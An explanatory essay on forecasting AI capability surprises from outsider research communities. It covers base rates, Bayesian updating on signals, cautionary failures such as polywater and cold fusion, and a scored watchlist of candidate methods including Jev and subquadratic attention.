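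Forecasters can also still look for replication, though it now often comes as a competing product, as when DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1. When several companies can do the same thing within months, the ability is unlikely to depend on one team's special preparation.

Improvement with computing power, the most useful signal before AlexNet, is now the hardest to observe. Outsiders often know neither how much computing a model used nor how smaller versions performed. They can use a capability index instead. Epoch AI's combines many benchmarks by assuming that

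score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests, so the index can continue after older benchmarks are nearly solved. Forecasters can then look for a break, meaning either one model far above the trend or several in a row that suggest a steeper one.

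A change in the rate of progress takes time to confirm. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best scores had been rising nearly twice as fast since about April 2024, some 20 months earlier. An index also doesn't show what caused the change. Outsiders learned that reinforcement learning was behind recent gains on Anthropic's own index only when Anthropic disclosed it. Scores on a company's own index are not comparable with Epoch AI's, and a company can choose which tests to include.

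System cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks, provide more detail. They often cover tests that no public benchmark includes, such as whether the model can carry out a cyberattack or do research on its own. A forecaster can compare successive cards to see which tests a model has nearly passed, since those are candidates for the next surprise. However, companies usually release the cards with the model, and they decide what to include. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major Claude model, yet outsiders have tended to overestimate how much computing went into those models.

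Job advertisements and changes of employer can show that a laboratory is moving into a new subject months before it publishes anything. Alpöge, for example, is a number theorist, and his presence at Anthropic was a hint that the company took research mathematics seriously. The hint was weak because large laboratories hire specialists in almost everything, and most of those hires lead to no famous result. Forecasters could usefully compare a laboratory's rate of hiring in one subject with its usual rate. A group moving together is more informative than one person, since it suggests that the company has approved a project.

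The remaining signal is the delay between what a laboratory has and what it releases. If capability doubles every T months and the delay is L months, internal models are ahead of public ones by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The Olympiad extrapolation has a three-month doubling time and a six-month delay, so the factor is four. Forecasters can estimate the delay by recording when a company first announces a result from an unreleased model and when the public can first use a model that does equally well. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release a model with its Olympiad system's mathematical ability for several months. This estimate is a minimum, because a company may have had the ability for some time before announcing it.

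The delay can decide whether a forecast is right. In November 2026, someone who tested only the public Claude models would have missed the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecasting question should therefore specify whether results from unreleased models count.

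## Estimating the odds for one marginal community

A good signal should raise a forecaster's estimate of a community's chances, but how high the estimate should go also depends on the base rate, which is how often marginal communities produce a breakthrough, regardless of signals. Forecasters can estimate the base rate from outsiders' share of past breakthroughs.

### From a share to a rate

The average rate for one marginal community is

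rate = (breakthroughs per decade × outsider share) / number of marginal communities

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has five breakthroughs a decade, that outsiders make 40% of them and that there are 200 marginal communities. Then

marginal: (5 × 0.4)/200 = 1% per decade

If 20 central communities make the other 60%, the rate for each is

central: (5 × 0.6)/20 = 15% per decade

Marginal communities make 40% of breakthroughs, but any one of them will probably produce none. A central community produces breakthroughs at 15 times the rate of a marginal one. For the two rates to be equal, marginal communities would have to make 91% of all breakthroughs, matching their share of all communities (200 of 220).

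These rates are for whole communities. If a central community has 1,000 researchers and a marginal one has 50, the marginal researchers are a third more productive per head (0.02% against 0.015%). That might persuade a funder to support them, but it doesn't make their community more likely to produce the next surprise.

All three inputs are uncertain. The table varies one at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

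| Input | Plausible range | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs per decade | 2 to 10 | 0.4% to 2% |
| Outsider share | 5% to 35% | 0.13% to 0.9% |
| Marginal communities | 50 to 5,000 | 4% to 0.04% |

The range for the share of breakthroughs made by outsiders comes from the strict and loose counts in other sciences, while the other two ranges are guesses. The number of communities matters most because it could be wrong by a factor of 100. The share matters less, since even if outsiders made every breakthrough, the rate would rise only from 1% to 2.5%.

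The number of communities depends on the map of science used. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans and Boyack, 2020) uses a map with about 100,000 communities across all subjects. If 1% of them worked on AI and were marginal, there would be 1,000, and the rate for each would be 0.2%. A coarser map would have fewer communities and a higher rate for each. The share and the number also have to use the same definition of "marginal". Combining the 35% share, which uses a loose definition, with a short list of communities that are both poor and excluded from the main venues would greatly exaggerate each one's chances.

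Measured growth rates for research topics provide a rough check on a rate of around 1% per decade for capability surprises. Gracia found that one PubMed topic in 70 tripled its yearly papers within three years and reached 100, while about one in eleven shrank by 30% or more. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that 30 of 223 AI conference topics (13.5%) at least tripled after 2022. But the five conferences studied grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple by increasing its share of papers by only about a third. Bursts of papers are also much more common than capability surprises, so the 1% rate is not obviously too low.

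### What the failures looked like

A forecaster can learn from histories of breakthroughs how often successful communities showed a signal, but not how often unsuccessful ones did. Gracia's detector, for example, dates the rise of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to July 2011, 29 months before its approval. But he chose the case because it was famous, and he says that a case chosen this way "demonstrates nothing". Many other drugs may have looked just as promising in 2011. A forecaster can correct for this by looking at failures too, and several well-known ones had impressive signals.

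Polywater research began in 1962, when Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist at a provincial Soviet institute, noticed that water that had condensed in very thin glass tubes separated into two parts, one unusually dense. Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020) describes how Boris Deryagin, who ran a leading institute in Moscow, took over the research. A British industrial laboratory followed his directions and reproduced the liquid. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, an American spectroscopy expert, reported in *Science* that the liquid's spectrum matched no known substance.

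Ten months later, Lippincott told a conference that he was having trouble repeating his results, and Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs reported that samples were badly contaminated. Rousseau later found that his own sweat had much the same spectrum as the samples. Deryagin eventually agreed that impurities explained the effect, according to Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973).

A forecaster who judged polywater by its paper count would have rated it highest just as the evidence for it was collapsing. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, lists 55 publications on polywater in 1969, 132 in 1970 and 129 in 1971. Such counts include papers that attack an idea as well as those that support it.

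Cold fusion grew even faster, with 246 publications in 1989 and 320 in 1990. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a simple cell of heavy water and palladium produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed it to nuclear fusion. Some laboratories also reported excess heat. But known fusion reactions leave products behind, including neutrons. The two most common reactions release about 3.3 and 4.0 million electronvolts each, so one watt of heat requires more than a trillion reactions a second, about half of which should release a neutron. The Energy Research Advisory Board calculated in *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required.

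That discrepancy was in the original announcement, so a physicist could have doubted the claim on the first day. Two months later, failed replications outnumbered successful ones, according to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported that the board's draft report in July already called the evidence "not persuasive". Supporters could still dismiss any negative result by saying the cell had not worked that time, and the board admitted it could not disprove every claim. A second government review reached much the same conclusion in 2004, according to Physics Today's *Cold fusion gets chilly encore* (2005).

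In late July 2023, a team at a Seoul start-up said that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Their evidence was a video of a sample partly levitating over a magnet and a sharp drop in electrical resistance. Physics World reports that a theoretical calculation then raised hopes, although it required copper atoms to be in positions that would be hard to achieve.

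Garisto reported in *Nature* that August that a Peking University team had explained the levitation as ordinary magnetism on 7 August. The next day, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences traced the fall in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity. On 14 August, a German group reported that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators. Of the three physics claims, this one came from the most marginal group, and the field settled it in about three weeks.

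### Two AI approaches that did not take over

AI approaches rarely fail this clearly, because a method can remain useful for some tasks long after it has stopped being likely to replace the mainstream approach.

Hierarchical temporal memory is one example. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, based it on a theory of the brain's outer layer, in which a hierarchy of similar units learns sequences and predicts what comes next. He founded a company, Numenta, to develop the approach. *New parallel programming language design* (2008) mentioned Numenta's plans for chips but warned that the learning algorithm was "yet-to-be-discovered". The approach later attracted outside interest, and *Porting HTM Models to the Heidelberg Neuromorphic Computing Platform* (2015) adapted it to brain-like hardware from a large European project.

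Hierarchical temporal memory had money, a distinctive theory and adoption by another group, but no wins on the benchmarks that other AI researchers used. Neural networks, by contrast, already had one of the best scores on handwritten digits when they were out of favour in 2005. Even *Symphony from Synapses* (2015), an enthusiastic account of hierarchical temporal memory, accepted that deep learning was better at tasks such as recognising objects in a still image. A forecaster could reasonably have lowered the odds of a capability surprise by then. *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) made the method up to ten times faster, but the method's main uses were still detecting anomalies and predicting sequences.

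Capsule networks had a much more prominent backer in Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced a working version with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers instead of the single number an ordinary unit produces, so it can describe an object's position and angle as well as its presence. The design was supposed to let a network break an object into parts, and the parts into smaller parts.

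The first capsule network did very well on handwritten digits, but its error on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 was 10.6%, when the best ordinary networks were below 4%. This was an early warning, although new methods often need time to catch up. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reported that nobody had made capsule networks work on datasets of a more realistic size "despite major efforts", and that the trained networks did not contain the hierarchy of parts that had motivated the design. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong, but that was weak evidence for his later idea of capsules.

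| Case | Encouraging signals | What was missing | When doubt was justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater | Eminent backer, replication, rapid growth | A pure sample | 10 months after the *Science* paper |
| Cold fusion | Some replications, very rapid growth | Enough fusion products | First day; stronger within 2 months |
| LK-99 | Video, fall in resistance, supportive theory | Replication with pure material | About 3 weeks |
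| Hierarchical temporal memory | Money, outside adoption | Wins on shared benchmarks | By about 2015 |
| Capsule networks | Eminent backer, good score on digits | Good results on harder images | 2017; stronger by 2023 |

These cases are as unusual among failures as neural networks are among successes. Most failed communities never attract hundreds of papers or a government inquiry. Forecasters can use famous failures to learn which signals can mislead, but to estimate how often those signals mislead, they need a sample that includes obscure failures too.

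### Is rejection a good sign?

Supporters of a neglected idea often point out that experts have also rejected ideas that turned out to be right. *Fringe Theories* (Gradowski, 2024) collects many examples. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria. In the nineteenth century, scientists proposed that birds could sense the Earth's magnetic field, and an eminent biologist called the idea absurd. A 1966 experiment showed that robins changed direction when coils altered the field around them.

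Gradowski tries to resolve a paradox that Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn discussed in the 1950s. Science has to protect established knowledge from fringe theories, but it also benefits from the few that are right. Gradowski argues that scientists should be much more tolerant of fringe theories, and that their low success rate proves little because researchers who ridicule an idea rarely test it properly.

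That may be true of bird navigation, but it doesn't explain the failures in physics. Laboratories around the world began testing cold fusion within hours, and the Energy Research Advisory Board estimated that Americans alone spent tens of millions of dollars on it. That spending casts doubt on Gradowski's claim that more tolerance need not require more resources. Gradowski also observes that nearly all the successful fringe theories studied came from outsiders or people without an institution. But most unsuccessful ones probably did too, so knowing that a theory came from an outsider doesn't help identify the good ones. Ridicule doesn't either, as the astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out, because people laugh at bad ideas as well as good ones.

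Rejection is evidence of merit only if experts reject good ideas more often than bad ones. Suppose they reject 80% of the outsider ideas that later succeed and 95% of those that fail (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for a rejection is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, which lowers a 1% chance of success to 0.84%. The ratio for an acceptance is 0.20/0.05 = 4, which raises it to 3.9%. Even though the experts in this example reject most of the good ideas, their rejections still count slightly against an idea.

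The reasons for a rejection matter more than the rejection itself. If reviewers dislike a whole class of methods and ignore the results, their verdict is almost uninformative and the forecaster should leave the odds unchanged. The odds should fall sharply when reviewers identify missing evidence that the claim predicts, as critics of cold fusion did when they pointed out that the experiments produced far fewer neutrons than fusion should.

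Forecasters can avoid much of the paradox because they can follow an idea without believing it. For example, someone can keep reading a community's papers while giving it a 1% chance. Gradowski likewise distinguishes tolerance from belief.

### Updating on a signal

To combine a base rate with a signal, it is easiest to use odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

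Suppose a signal appears before 80% of successes and 5% of failures. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. A chance of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, so

new odds = (1/99) × 16 = 0.16

new probability = 0.16/1.16 = 14%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 marginal communities, 100 succeed, and 80 of those show the signal. Of the 9,900 that fail, 495 also show it. So 575 communities show the signal, and 80 of them, or 14%, succeed. In a central community, the same signal would raise the probability of success from 15% to 74%.

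The rate among failures deserves the most attention. If every success showed the signal instead of 80%, the result would rise only from 14% to 17%. If 10% of failures showed it instead of 5%, the result would fall to 7.5%. Yet histories of breakthroughs leave this rate out, and measuring it takes many cases. If one failure in a sample of 20 shows the signal, the best estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 25%, where the likelihood ratio is only 3.2.

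Research on scientific collaboration shows how little a single failed case can establish. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, studied who had written papers with whom in eight fields. In each they fitted

links = A × (authors)^α

If α is above 1, the average author gains co-authors as the field grows. The seven other fields, which included string theory and carbon nanotubes, had values from 1.05 to 1.38. At 1.38, doubling the number of authors raises the links per author by 30%. Cold fusion had a value of 0.99, and its small groups never joined into one large network. Bettencourt and Kaiser's follow-up, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, suggested that policymakers could use the appearance of such a network to recognise a new field.

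The raw counts are seven out of seven successes and none out of one failure, which would make the likelihood ratio infinite. A common correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the signal and one without:

(8/9)/(1/3) = 2.7

This raises a 1% probability to only 2.6%. The signal may also come late. Quantum computing's network did not become denser until the mid-1990s, so a forecaster in 1993 would have put it in the same category as cold fusion. Bettencourt and Kaiser think a denser network is probably necessary for a field to succeed but not sufficient.

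Khanbayov and Kurban's detector has many more failures behind it. It looks for AI topics that are new, fast-growing, present at several conferences and still fairly small. It flagged 71 topics, of which 19 at least tripled and 52 did not. Its likelihood ratio is the odds among flagged topics divided by the odds among all topics:

(19/52)/(30/193) = 2.4

With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.6 to 3.4. If the ratio also held for capability surprises, which nobody has tested, a flag would raise a 1% probability of a surprise to 2.3%. Some of the false alarms were close to being successes. Papers on federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data, reached 2.5 times their 2022 level. The detector also missed interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to count as new.

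### Signals that share a cause

Forecasters can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent among successes and also among failures. Signals about research communities seldom meet this condition. In 2025 Khanbayov and Kurban's detector flagged "agent", "agents", "llm agents" and "multi-agent system" as separate topics. These are overlapping names for the same research, so together they should raise a 1% chance to about 2.3%, as one flag would. Treating them as four independent signals would give a combined likelihood ratio of 2.35⁴, or about 30, and raise the chance to 24%.

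The overlap between pieces of evidence can be harder to see. Ackermann found that the numbers of authors and papers rose and fell together for both polywater and cold fusion, and suggested using just one of them. LK-99's levitation and fall in resistance both came from impure samples, though they looked like two separate signs of superconductivity. The laboratories that confirmed polywater had prepared it in much the same way, so they could all repeat the same mistake.

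A second signal should be judged by how much it adds once the first is known:

second ratio = P(second | first, success) / P(second | first, failure)

Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, would together raise a probability of 1% to 72%. But if enthusiasm produces both signals, the second might appear in 90% of the successes that show the first and in half of the failures that show the first. The second signal's ratio would then be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the final probability would be 23%.

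When there are too few cases to estimate these figures, a forecaster can group the signals by likely cause and count only the strongest in each group. More papers, authors and press coverage would usually belong in one group, while a result that enthusiasm alone could not produce belongs in another. For cold fusion, the Energy Research Advisory Board wanted researchers to measure heat and look for fusion products in the same cell at the same time. For an AI method, the equivalent might be a test that another team designs and keeps private until the system is finished.

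## Building and scoring a watchlist

Even a marginal community with a promising signal usually has only a few per cent chance of producing a capability surprise, and there may be hundreds of such communities, too many for any forecaster to study. A watchlist limits the work to a few communities that the forecaster checks on a schedule, and it gives each one a written probability that later results can prove wrong.

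### Choosing the communities

The forecaster first draws up a pool of candidates using an entry rule that someone else could apply. For example, the pool might include every community outside the leading laboratories that has published a new AI method, or a tool for AI research, in the past two years and has at least one measured result. If this gives 60 communities, the forecaster might pick 12 for the watchlist and keep the other 48 on file, because judging the choice later requires knowing what happened to the rest.

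The leading laboratories need no pool, since there are few enough to follow them all. A reasonable division of time is:

| Group | Share of time | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | 50% | New abilities, hiring, unpopular research bets |
| Small groups with rival methods | 25% | Outside tests, results from larger models |
| Neighbouring disciplines that supply tools | 15% | Things that have become cheap to check, measure or simulate |
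| Communities little read in English | 10% | Methods and tests that English-language rankings leave out |

An extra hour of monitoring is useful only if it might change a forecaster's probability. Within days, other people report most of what the leading laboratories publish, while small groups have fewer readers and usually explain their methods. That is a reason to give small groups more time than their record alone would suggest. Leading laboratories built most of the systems behind past AI surprises, and outsiders made roughly 5% to 35% of major advances in other sciences, so dividing time in those proportions would give the laboratories at least 65%.

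Neighbouring disciplines are more likely to supply a missing tool than a finished system. Logicians, for example, wrote the formal languages that now let computers check proofs produced by AI. For communities that publish in other languages, a forecaster can start with one forum and one conference per language and use machine translation. The 10% share is a guess, and the forecaster should revise all four shares once there are results to score.

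### Records and triggers

Every community on the list needs a record with the same headings: the capability that would count as a surprise, the best result so far, the size of the model, the current probability, and the date and reason for each change. The developer's figures and outsiders' figures belong in separate columns. The record should also track the five signals seen before AlexNet, including wins on related tasks and staff moves.

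A monthly check of half an hour is enough for most of the 12, and the other 48 need a quick look twice a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. It recommends deciding in advance which observable events will prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. For a single community, the triggers can be smaller:

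- Another group gets a similar gain with its own code and its own trained model.
- The method keeps improving over three model sizes, each several times larger than the last.
- A leading laboratory releases a product that works the same way.
- The method matches the standard one on a hidden test at the same cost.

Any of these should prompt a closer look within a week. The forecaster reads the method, looks for the strongest criticism, runs a test if possible, and then writes down a probability, even if it hasn't changed.

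### Jev

On 14 September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that makes decisions without writing text. A program sends it information, such as a customer's complaint, along with questions that each have a fixed set of possible answers. Jev returns a probability for every answer in one pass, whereas a language model writes its reply one fragment at a time. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, said that Jev matched existing language models on such tasks and was 40 to 200 times faster. Ferreira (2026), in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, reported the claim as 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper. TypeSafe is small but not an outsider to the field, since its founder, Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

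Outside measurements show a much smaller advantage. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives median response times of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for six language models, which makes Jev between 1.1 and 5 times faster. A thousand decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the language models, so at least one of them was cheaper than Jev. Almeida's results differ in large part because they compare Jev with frontier models that take 3 to 329 seconds to respond.

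Jev's accuracy held up better. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev beat Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, on 27 of 37 public datasets. Jev did worse when it had to choose a series of actions. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 35% of the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen. Jev often repeated actions that had achieved nothing.

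Tests of whether Jev's probabilities can be trusted have given conflicting results. Deußer and colleagues found them well calibrated for multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers given 80% were right about 80% of the time. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found Jev systematically underconfident. Part of the difference may be that *TypedBench* used newly generated questions that Jev could not have seen in training, while the 37 datasets had been public for some time. *TypedBench* also found that rewording a rule without changing its meaning could shift Jev's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

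Competitors appeared quickly. By 20 September, Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) listed the best open imitation at 74.7 on a combined measure of accuracy, calibration, speed and cost, against Jev's 75.4. By 14 October, *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) could include a similar OpenAI service in its comparison of 14 models. Adoption by rivals was a good sign for deep networks before AlexNet, but it is weaker evidence of a coming surprise here because language models could already make these decisions. A forecaster who checked only every three months could have missed the whole sequence.

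A Korean survey of the imitations, *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), points out that all three rankings of these models use English data. Only two of the 70 models in one ranking list Korean as a supported language. A group with an excellent Korean-language model could therefore be well ahead in Korea without appearing near the top of any of the three rankings.

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10, and Sharma and colleagues spent about $5 testing it. Some candidates are therefore cheap enough for forecasters to test themselves instead of waiting for someone else's experiment.

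### SubQ and its rivals

A standard Transformer compares every token (a word or part of one) with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. The start-up Subquadratic builds models that compare each token only with those most likely to be relevant. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reported in June that the model needed 64.5 times less computing than standard attention on a million tokens, and that it found a single fact planted among 12 million tokens with near-perfect accuracy.

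Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) followed on 2 December. Savant accepts four million tokens and, by the company's figures, scores 92.6% at that length on RULER. Some of RULER's 13 tasks require tracing and combining facts, which is harder than finding one planted fact. The company's June RULER score of 99.12% was at only 128,000 tokens.

The company also says that Savant starts answering after 10.28 seconds with one million tokens and after 45.00 seconds with four million. If the time grows as a power of the length, the exponent is

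ln(45.00/10.28)/ln(4) = 1.07

An exponent of 1 would mean the time grows in proportion to the text's length, and standard attention tends towards 2 on very long texts. These are the developer's own measurements, so an outside tester should repeat the timings and check accuracy on documents the company did not choose.

A second group reduces the same computation in a different way. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) describes a method from the company Zyphra that arranges summaries of the text in a tree and searches it from the top. With 100 branches at each level, three levels cover a million tokens. A search that followed a single branch at each level would make 300 comparisons instead of a million, though a real search follows several. Developers can add the method to an existing model by training it on a billion more tokens. Zyphra's work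 does not replicate SubQ's results, but it makes the general idea less dependent on one company's claims. The watchlist entry should therefore be "subquadratic attention", with both companies under it.

### Pathway and small recursive models

The start-up Pathway published a language model called the Dragon Hatchling in September 2025. Its units interact locally and strengthen the connections they use together, somewhat like neurons. Pathway's researchers reported that it performed about as well as Transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion weights. An outside test at a larger size would be the most useful new evidence, because Pathway ran the comparison itself and a billion weights is small for a modern language model.

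Small recursive reasoning models apply one small network to a puzzle many times, improving a draft answer at each pass. In 2025 the company Sapient reported that its model with 27 million weights scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden. It also found that repeatedly improving the draft accounted for most of the model's performance, and that the brain-inspired design Sapient had emphasised added little.

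Later that year, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 7 million weights. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 40% and 6%. Outside scores were lower than the developers' in all three comparisons, so a forecaster should expect outside testing of this community's next claim to give a slightly lower score. Large language models score far higher on both benchmarks, and the surprise would be a model this small matching them.

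### One question for each

A good question asks about the evidence that is still missing. These four close on 31 December 2027.

| Candidate | Question | Resolution rule | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Will Jev complete at least 70% of ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks? | The forecaster runs the test code from Deußer and colleagues on the newest version. No if Jev is unavailable. | 35% |
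| SubQ | Will a SubQ model score at least 85% on RULER at 4 million tokens in an outside test? | Yes if testers with no financial tie to Subquadratic publish the score and settings. No if nobody does. | 30% |
| Pathway | Will a Dragon Hatchling model with at least 7 billion weights match a Transformer of the same size and training data? | Yes if a group without Pathway staff reports an average no more than one point lower on five or more benchmarks. Otherwise no. | 4% |
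| Small recursive models | Will a model that first appears in 2027 and has under 100 million weights score at least 50% on ARC-AGI-2? | Yes if the ARC Prize Foundation confirms the score on hidden puzzles. Otherwise no. | 10% |

The probabilities are judgements. For SubQ, much of the doubt is about whether anyone will run such a long test and publish the result. The forecaster can run the Jev test, so that question can be resolved even if nobody else runs it. If these were a group's recorded forecasts, only the last two outcomes would count as capability surprises under the 10% convention.

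### Sealing the list

A forecaster who keeps the list in an ordinary file can change it later, or simply remember it as better than it was. In October 2026 Gracia proposed a remedy for lists of research topics, which he calls a sealed bet. The forecaster fixes four things before anyone can know the outcome:

- the date after which the method may use no new information;
- the pool of candidates;
- the rule that decides success and failure;
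- the comparison with chance, using random draws from the same pool.

Each of Gracia's lists has 20 places. He judges the entries by the same rule as his other PubMed topics (yearly papers must triple and reach 100), and counts a fall of 30% or more as a failure. To seal a list, he runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different string. He then puts a record of the string in Bitcoin's public ledger, which proves that the list existed by the date of the record without revealing its contents.

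Gracia's detector appears to do much better than chance so far. It filled 120 places using data from 2017 to 2022, and 85 of them succeeded. Only one in 70 of all tracked topics passes the success test, and random draws from the detector's own candidates would average 26.7 successes. Only three places failed, compared with 15.1 expected by chance. Some topics appeared in several years, so the 85 successes cover 63 different topics. Gracia also tried nine variations of the success rule, and the detector always had at least 2.5 times as many successes as expected by chance.

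However, he knew these outcomes when he developed the detector, so they can't show how well it forecasts. He has not published how it works, and he has a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that owns it and sells its lists. Burst detection, a public method that looks for sudden increases in how often a topic appears, found 45 successes and 10 failures when Gracia applied it to all the tracked topics. Chance would give 1.8 successes and 10.3 failures, so burst detection helps find successes but doesn't help avoid failures. Forecasters can use it without buying anything.

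The real test will come when Gracia judges six sealed lists, five in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Only the fifth and sixth use exactly the program that produced the 85 successes. If it keeps performing as well, about 14 of the 20 topics on each list will succeed, compared with about 4.5 by chance. If topics succeeded independently, a list would get nine or more successes by luck only about 2% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because related topics tend to grow together.

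Timing is a weakness of the first five bets. Gracia sealed them 14 to 15 months after the detector's intended data cutoff. He says the detector used no later data, but by then he had seen the literature himself. A forecaster starting now can avoid this problem by sealing the list on the day of the data cutoff.

### From paper counts to capabilities

Gracia's success rule measures attention, which is a poor guide to what works. He tested whether a strong early signal could distinguish 109 drug molecules that survived development from 16 that did not, and it did no better than chance. A watchlist for capability surprises needs a success rule based on what systems can do.

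Scoring a watchlist only on capability surprises would take too long. If each community has a 1% chance of producing one per decade, 12 communities would produce one in about 80 years. Even if the forecaster had picked communities with ten times the average chance, the wait would be about eight years. The rule should therefore score a smaller and more common outcome and tally surprises separately.

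One possibility is to keep the shape of Gracia's rule. The tripling of papers becomes a halving of the error rate, and the minimum of 100 papers becomes a requirement to match the standard method. Let E₀ be the community's error on a chosen task at the start, E₂ its error two years later and S₂ the error of the best standard method at the same cost. Then

advance: E₂ ≤ 0.5 × E₀ and E₂ ≤ S₂

failure: E₂ ≥ 0.9 × E₀, or no outside test

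Anything else gets no verdict. Jev, for example, left 65% of the ALFWorld tasks unfinished. To count as an advance, it would have to halve that to 32.5% and do at least as well as a language model that costs the same to run.

Many ideas from small groups succeed only after a larger laboratory adopts them. The rule should score ideas rather than companies, so it should count those successes if the laboratory names the method and a published test shows that removing it makes the system worse.

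The comparison with chance works as before. Suppose 9 of the 60 communities in the pool make an advance. A random list of 12 would contain 1.8 of them on average, four or more about 7% of the time, and five or more about 1% of the time. Four correct choices would be encouraging, and five would be fairly strong evidence that the forecaster chose well.

Choosing well is different from forecasting well, and the written probabilities test the second. A colleague who has not followed the communities should answer the same questions on the same day. If the watcher gave probability w to what happened and the colleague gave c, the watching gained

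log₂(w/c) bits

Suppose the watcher gives the Jev question 35% and the colleague gives it 20%. If Jev reaches 70%, the watcher gains 0.81 bits. If it doesn't, the watcher loses 0.30 bits, because log₂(0.65/0.80) is negative. The watcher will learn little from one year of questions, but after several years the totals for each group of communities will show where the hours were useful.

### AI models as watchers

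Language models can read far more papers than a person can, so they are obvious candidates for this work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with CUSP, a set of questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right mechanism for an advance from four options 79.2% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

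The yes-or-no result may be weaker evidence about foresight than it seems. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, hardly better than on later ones, even though the answers could have been in that data. Many questions depend on a small detail, and few human experts would do well on those either. In one example, the model had to predict whether researchers would find that certain drugs made opioids relieve pain better in mice without worsening two side effects. It answered "no" to the true finding and "yes" to an altered version.

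All six models also predicted dates that were too late, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months on average. Part of this is a selection effect, because every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster who expected some of the advances to take until 2030 would look late on the ones that came early. The results from Wu and colleagues are still a reason to check a model's dates against past errors before relying on them.

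*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark about AI research, built from 98,000 recent papers. In one task, models receive the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper, then try to write its title and abstract. Another model rates the similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64. Submitting one of the earlier papers scored 4.31, so GPT-5 added only 1.3 points, and a real forecaster would not know which earlier papers to start from. When the researchers used models to simulate a year of research, the resulting papers were less varied and less novel than the real ones. This is a particular drawback for finding marginal communities, whose work tends to be unusual.

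Systems built specially for forecasting do much better on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one came third in a 2026 Metaculus tournament of about 50 questions, behind two people, and judges the best systems and the best humans too close to rank. The same company's system had fallen to 40th midway through the next tournament, so luck plays a large part. The questions were about events such as elections and military strikes. There is less evidence about how well these systems predict long-range or very unusual events, and most capability surprises look like that beforehand.

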